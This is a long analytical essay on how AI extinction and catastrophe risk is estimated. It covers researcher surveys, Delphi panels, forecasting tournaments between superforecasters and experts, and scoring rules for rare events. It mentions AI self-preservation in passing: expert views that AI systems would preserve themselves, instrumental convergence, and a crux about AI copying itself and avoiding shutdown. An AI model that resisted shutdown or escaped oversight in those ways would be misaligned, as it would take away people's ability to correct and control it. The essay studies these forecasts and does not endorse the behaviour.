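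Some researchers did decline to take part because of the survey's content. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and chose not to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer".

Grace's most interesting defence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She concludes that researchers with a strong interest in AI risk can't have produced the overall figure.

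That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the sample was unbiased, because everyone in this group had also chosen to take the survey. The result also suggests that the 5% reflects little knowledge. Some of these people had chosen an option that gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example, yet their group's median matched the whole sample's. Perhaps a few seconds' thought is enough to reach the same answer as years of study, or perhaps people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but not ridiculous". The friend who knew nothing about volcanoes also said 5%, which was about 700 times too high.

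A median can also hide differences between groups, because people round their answers. Grace reports that the 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, the same as the median, so opinions could shift noticeably before the median moved. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers.

Grace's evidence supports both readings. Campaigners probably didn't inflate the median, and many of the researchers who answered hadn't thought much about the question. We could learn more by asking the same researchers about unfamiliar hazards with known rates. If they also gave a supervolcano 5%, their 5% for AI would be very weak evidence about AI.

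Despite this criticism, the survey still supports a more modest claim. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and Grace points out that the survey disproves this. Her argument holds even if the 5% figure is inaccurate, as long as many researchers don't dismiss the danger when asked.

### The event in the question

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

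| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet researchers gave it a higher median and mean probability. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

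The 100-year limit had surprisingly little effect. Researchers may think nearly all of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so these should be nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap.

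All three questions about extinction also cover a permanent loss of power. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for each outcome. A headline that says researchers see a 5% chance of extinction leaves out the loss of power.

The definition matters even more for the Queensland and MIT study's result that 18 of 24 risks are more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further measures. The study would count a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also over $100 billion in losses or a civilization-scale loss of privacy. The organizers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. If experts added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would be enough to reach the new threshold.

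With that definition, 18 of 24 is much less surprising. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, opens with the headline result and explains the threshold later, so a hurried reader could imagine something close to extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

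The 18 results alone don't give the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because that depends on how the risks are correlated. If each risk were exactly 10%, the probability would be 85% if the risks were independent but only 10% if they always happened together. The organizers didn't ask for this joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. They also call 10% a reference level, not an objective threshold, because small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. For false information, the estimate was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. This interval reflects only the variation between experts, not whether experts as a group are right.

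### The form of the answer

People can give very different answers to the same question depending on how they have to express them. In a study connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, researchers asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. They asked some for a percentage, as is usual. They showed others the odds of some unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second method produced estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

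The second method changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The lightning example may have made tiny answers seem sensible, and more common dangers might have led to higher answers. But asking for a percentage instead of "1 in X" encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, which makes a belief like one in a million awkward to express.

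Grace doubts that AI researchers wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone rounding a tiny probability to a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and many researchers gave answers well above 10%, which are even harder to explain as rounding. She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. These points are reasonable, but the result still suggests that many members of the public have no stable probability in mind for a survey to measure. The obvious next step would be to try both methods on AI researchers, whose mathematical training might make them more consistent.

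The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, each with a label. The lowest was "under 5%", which groups a 4% risk with a one-in-a-billion risk. The median fell in the middle range, 40–60%, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip". The mean was 50.5%, and 57% of people put the risk at 40% or higher. If everyone had chosen at random, those figures would have been 50% and 57%.

After the event, 61% of people gave the same answer, compared with about 14% expected by chance, so the audience wasn't choosing at random. But the answer ranges may have drawn uncertain people towards the middle. The median might have been lower with more options below 5%.

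The Delphi experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the study's two highest results of 21.5% and 21%. The experts can't all have done this, because an even spread gives an average severity of 3 out of 5, and they averaged about 3.5 for the worst risks. But a scale with different levels might still have led to a different probability of catastrophe.

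An open question about worries avoids suggesting a number, but it measures what concerns people most, not how likely they think it is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers gave a very different impression from the surveys of extinction risk. AI Impacts criticizes this survey for its 4% response rate, but the same answers from a perfect sample still wouldn't contradict the earlier results. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

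### How much selection and wording explain

| Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | The researchers' event, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

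The safety leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. For a rough comparison, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, assuming rapid AI progress. If the safety leaders also attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI, their median of 25% would fall to about 17% for AI alone.

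That is still more than three times the researchers' median. Their median ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded, so wording could explain some of the remaining gap. That leaves a factor of roughly two to three to be explained by selection and by more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. This is a crude estimate, partly because "permanent disempowerment" is so vague. One of the leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

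Nobody can divide up the Harvard difference this way, because several factors changed together. Kestin and Soares list the self-selected audience, the assumption about unimpeded companies, the answer ranges and the passage of time. If they had asked a random half of the audience the researchers' original question, they could have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience.

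The survey does show how easily such opinions change. After a talk, discussion and questions lasting about an hour, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. The mean rose by more than it differed between any two of the researchers' three questions. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

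### Combining people who disagree

The mean of the researchers' answers to the first question is more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The experts may also belong to separate camps, which is a more serious problem that choosing a different average can't fix.

Field found two clusters of belief among experts. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group expects advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. If half of a panel puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 30%, the mean is 15.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. Reporting both figures and the disagreement behind them would be more useful.

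The least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. This term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may help, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the subject, so their lack of worry could explain their unfamiliarity.

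About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, so we can't learn what probability experts have in mind by counting how many are "concerned".

The Delphi method is meant to reduce disagreement that comes from misunderstanding. In the Queensland and MIT study, experts gave their ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague, and sharing reasons lets someone who has misread a definition correct the mistake.

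The rounds add arguments but no new observations of catastrophes. Experts may also move towards the group's answers just because they can see them, so agreement at the end doesn't prove accuracy. In this study, each expert's earlier answers were already filled in at the next round, which saved time but may have discouraged changes. The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues rightly present this as a finding rather than a failure of the method.

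### Weighting experts by test questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Along with the real questions, the organizer asks about quantities that the experts don't know but the organizer can check. For each of these quantities, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below, respectively.

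These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An interval that never contains the truth adds zero. With N test questions, the expert's calibration score is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2NI. This is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

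Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions by giving a low, middle and high value. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, one falls above it, and four fall inside the range on each side of the middle value. This expert's calibration score is about 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three true values fall below them, three fall above, and only two fall inside on each side of the middle value. This expert's score is about 0.002.

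An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. He usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. The organizer then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. In the example, the first expert would have nearly all the influence.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. A panel on volcanoes can answer questions about the records of past eruptions, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Questions about AI progress are the obvious substitute. The 2023 survey could supply some, since each researcher estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, such as building a payment-processing website. Four questions are too few to score anyone reliably, but a new panel could answer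 more.

Even a good score on such questions might reflect the wrong skill. Kestin and Soares note that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. Someone who foresaw this understood something about how fast AI progresses, but could still be wrong about whether people can control the resulting systems. Cooke's method would give that person's estimates more weight on both questions.

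## Comparing superforecasters with experts

Superforecasters earned that label mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a couple of years. AI experts know the subject better but usually have no forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see how far apart their estimates were and whether either group could persuade the other.

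### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Institute, swaps the two counts, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.) Participants first made forecasts alone. Next they joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then a mixed team, and finally they read another team's arguments, revising their forecasts along the way.

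Most forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts and scored higher the closer they came. It paid bonuses to participants who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

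The table gives the median forecasts for AI. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The experts in the table are the 30 or so who specialized in AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
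| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100.

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Evidence about AI can't explain that, so part of each estimate probably came from people's existing sense of how fragile the world is. Recruitment may also have contributed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

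People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top-scoring fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, instead of 3%. This is a weak reason to trust the low estimates, because that fifth was only five people and the scores measure skill at predicting other people's forecasts, which is different from skill at predicting what will happen in 2100. The superforecasters' better scores came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

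The two groups disagreed less about how to spend money. When the Institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. This was true even of the most active participants, who had money to gain by persuading people.

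The result suggests that both groups already had much the same evidence, but differed in their prior beliefs or in how they interpreted the evidence. If the experts had been more worried because they knew facts that the superforecasters didn't, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap.

New evidence wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Suppose both groups learn of an event and agree that it is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction by 2100 as if it won't. Each group should then double its odds. The experts would go from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%, leaving them still almost eight times apart. It would take twelve such events in a row to bring both groups above 90%. People can therefore reason well from the same data and still disagree for a long time if the data are weak and their priors are far apart.

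But the tournament was not a very good test of whether arguments persuade people. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In comments on the Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, waiting more than a week for feedback, and struggling with other people's hurried notes. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to the task. Some arguments may have failed to persuade because hardly anyone read them properly.

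A survey after the tournament tested one explanation for the gap, which is that experts simply expected advanced AI sooner. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold, so timing explains little of it. Moving the deadline to 2200 as well brought the medians to 3% and 7%, which is much closer. (The comparison is rough, because the later questions didn't say that AI had to be the cause.)

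### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI progress, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

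| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this should favour the experts depends on whether we assume the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same improvement in language models led to all four. If they count as one surprise, the factor is only about 2.5, which seems nearer the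 truth. Either way, this is evidence about who understood the pace of AI, not about whether very capable systems would kill people.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

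Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The largest difference between groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This record therefore gives no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate to the 3% estimate, or the reverse. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. They can't replace a judgement about extinction, because the no-change rule would predict survival even in the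 year humanity went extinct. But if individual insight added so little to a trend line over three years, it is hard to be confident that it adds much over eighty years.

Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so it does little to settle the argument about extinction. The best forecasters did not cluster around 0.1% or around 10%, so their accuracy gives no reason to favor either figure, though this doesn't make every long-run estimate equally good. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* suggests that the test had so little power because participants agreed much more about AI in the near term than about its risks, which left few disagreements for the early results to settle.

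The pattern in AI forecasts has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

### Roots of disagreement

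In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The Institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

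The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. The Institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about superforecasters and experts in general. The project is more useful for its findings on the causes of the disagreement.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader pointed out at least one lapse: the worried group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version left this out. The claim was not obscure, since Soares had already made it in his review of Carlsmith.

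The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If no such ability had appeared by 2030, the worried group would be somewhat reassured.

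Even this question would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress seemed to matter less. Better cruxes may exist, but the Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would close most of the gap. If they expected the same answer and agreed on what it meant, their estimates would already be closer.

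Beliefs about the longer run explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group thought there was an 88% chance. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

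The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These estimates are surprisingly close, given that the two groups were more than a hundredfold apart about 2100. The longer deadline doesn't fully explain the agreement, because the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms, including major declines in population or very low well-being. Still, most of the sceptics evidently didn't think advanced AI was safe, but thought the worst of its effects were a long way off.

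The two groups reached these beliefs from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. These are different reference classes, so they give different priors before anyone has looked at an AI system.

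The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the report replied that anybody who predicts a break with the past needs such an argument, because precedent counts against the prediction. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to convince people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The second reader has a point, but it is weaker now. Superforecasters gave the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, so their caution about breaks with the past has misled them about AI at least once.

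Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable for each person, but it means the 11 estimates in a group are not 11 independent pieces of evidence.

### The panel in 2026

The Institute has run a standing panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

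The ninth round of questions, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included a question on the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' overall medians in its account of AI-generated forecasts and their conditional medians in its report on the round.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
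|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the same kind of catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The new medians are less than half as high, even though AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The two groups are made up of different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament had about 30 AI experts, many of whom probably came from circles that worry about existential risk, while the new panel has hundreds of people, including economists and policy researchers. For 2100, the experts' median in 2022 was almost six times the superforecasters', while the new panel's is only a little more than twice that same superforecaster median. Choosing different experts may have narrowed the gap more than months of argument did.

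The assumed pace of AI progress has a large effect by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Switching from the slow scenario to the rapid one multiplies the experts' median by about 12 for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100. By the cut-offs given earlier, changing this one assumption is enough to make the 2030 estimate assumption-driven and the other two mixed. Changing the experts' other judgements too could only widen the range.

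The two conditional figures don't isolate the causal effect of faster progress, because a forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies. Some panelists did make a causal claim, saying that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Others expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die.

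### A share mistaken for a probability

To combine the conditional figures into an overall one, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall median of 2% for 2050 would imply a probability of 25%, but the overall median of 5% for 2100 would imply 37.5%, so a reader can't work out the probability from the medians.

For the panel's first report, in November 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report described this as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030, which would have been the missing number, but the Institute hadn't asked for that probability.

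An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. If p is the chance that progress really is rapid, a careful panelist's answer would be

expected share = p × (share choosing "rapid" if it is) + (1 − p) × (share choosing "rapid" if it isn't)

Suppose a panelist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. An answer of 23% then implies that p is only about 4%. If the panelist instead expects 60% to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and none to choose it otherwise, the same answer implies that p is about 38%.

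Nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from their answers, partly because they may not all have answered the same question. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving a plain probability by mistake. After readers raised the problem, the Institute changed its report in early December to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

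The Institute had a sensible reason for asking about the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the votes, so the Institute can score the forecasts. Asking for both numbers would have kept this advantage and also shown what the experts believed. The mistake affected one of 18 questions and not the catastrophe figures, which came from a separate question. But it leaves readers without the most obvious source for deciding how much weight to put on rapid progress.

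That weight should probably be higher now than when the panel answered. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The median expert in an early round also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous, hard math problems) by 2040. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. These results fit poorly with a future in which AI is merely an assistant, though they don't amount to the rapid scenario, which also requires great physical skill.

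Superforecasters have been changing their minds about the pace of AI progress faster than experts have. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts of when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Because experts tended to expect such milestones sooner in 2022, this reversal means a reader can no longer assume that superforecasters give low estimates of risk because they expect slow progress.

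### Smaller harms

The ninth round also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were now slightly more worried than the experts. Their strong doubts about extinction in 2022 didn't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

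The experts' median falls from 62% for this event to 2% for a global catastrophe. Some fall is inevitable because the threshold for deaths rises from 50 to about 800 million, but the size of the fall depends on whether a failure that kills dozens could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Accidents and attacks on that scale have happened before, which may be why the two groups nearly agree about the smaller events.

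We may soon be able to check this forecast. Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035.

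## Testing whether a good track record carries over to rare disasters

If AI causes a disaster by 2031, we can check who predicted it, but we can't do the same for extinction by 2100. People who rely on extinction estimates therefore often point to the forecaster's record on other questions. That record supports the estimate only if scores can reveal the errors that matter for rare events, and if skill on ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented ones.

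### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as their probabilities imply, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days to take an umbrella.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. The two best known are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If q is the probability that the forecaster gave an event, then

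Brier score = (1 − q)² if it happens, q² if it doesn't

Logarithmic score = ln q if it happens, ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

A perfect forecast scores zero under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Worse forecasts have Brier scores closer to 1 and logarithmic scores further below zero.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
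| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is three times as large for the one-in-a-million forecast. A forecast of zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will report the high end of it to avoid the huge penalty. A footnote to their essay clarifies that the best answer is the mean of the range, which can be well above the median. But reporting the mean doesn't inflate the estimate. If a forecaster finds one in a million and 2% equally plausible,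 the mean is about 1%, and over many such cases the event would happen about 1% of the time.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that scores can't be used to identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster by construction. But for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

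Their calculation is simple. Call G's floor ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of the questions, and on those F's average lead is tiny, so over all questions it is of the order of ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. The scores themselves vary a great deal through luck, with a variance that they put at about 0.1. To find a lead of ε² in that much noise takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, and to find a lead of ε³ takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. (These are orders of magnitude. With the constants included, the hundred million becomes about two billion.)

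Nearly all of that noise comes from assuming that F and G answer different questions. G might then score better just by drawing easier ones. If both answer the same questions, they score identically on every question where the true probability is 1% or more, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison.

The remaining questions have a true probability p below ε. If the event doesn't happen, F gains a little on G:

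ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε − p

If it does happen, F loses much more, ln(ε/p). F's average lead on a question with probability p is therefore about

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

As p ranges evenly from 0 to ε, the first part averages ε/2 and the second averages ε/4, so the mean lead is ε/4. Almost all the variance comes from the few events that happen, and it is the average of

p [ln(ε/p)]²

which is also ε/4. After n of these questions, F is ahead by nε/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

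n = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 10.8/ε

With ε at 0.01, that is about 1,080 questions. If the questions cover the whole range of probabilities, only one in a hundred is useful, so the total is about 108,000. The same calculation works for the Brier score, where the mean lead on the useful questions is ε²/3 and the variance is ε³/3.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
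| The same questions, all probabilities | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic because it assumes a bell curve, which is less accurate when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 questions, and F needs nearly 1,400 to reach 95%. That is still tens of thousands of times fewer than a hundred million.

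A tester could check G's calibration without F by collecting 1,000 events that G rated 1% likely and counting how many happened. G's forecasts imply ten, but in the thought experiment about five would happen. If G were calibrated, five or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable". Asking both forecasters about the same thousand or so unlikely events would probably be enough to detect a floor of 1%. The test should use only unlikely events, because two real forecasters also disagree about likely ones, and those disagreements would reintroduce the noise.

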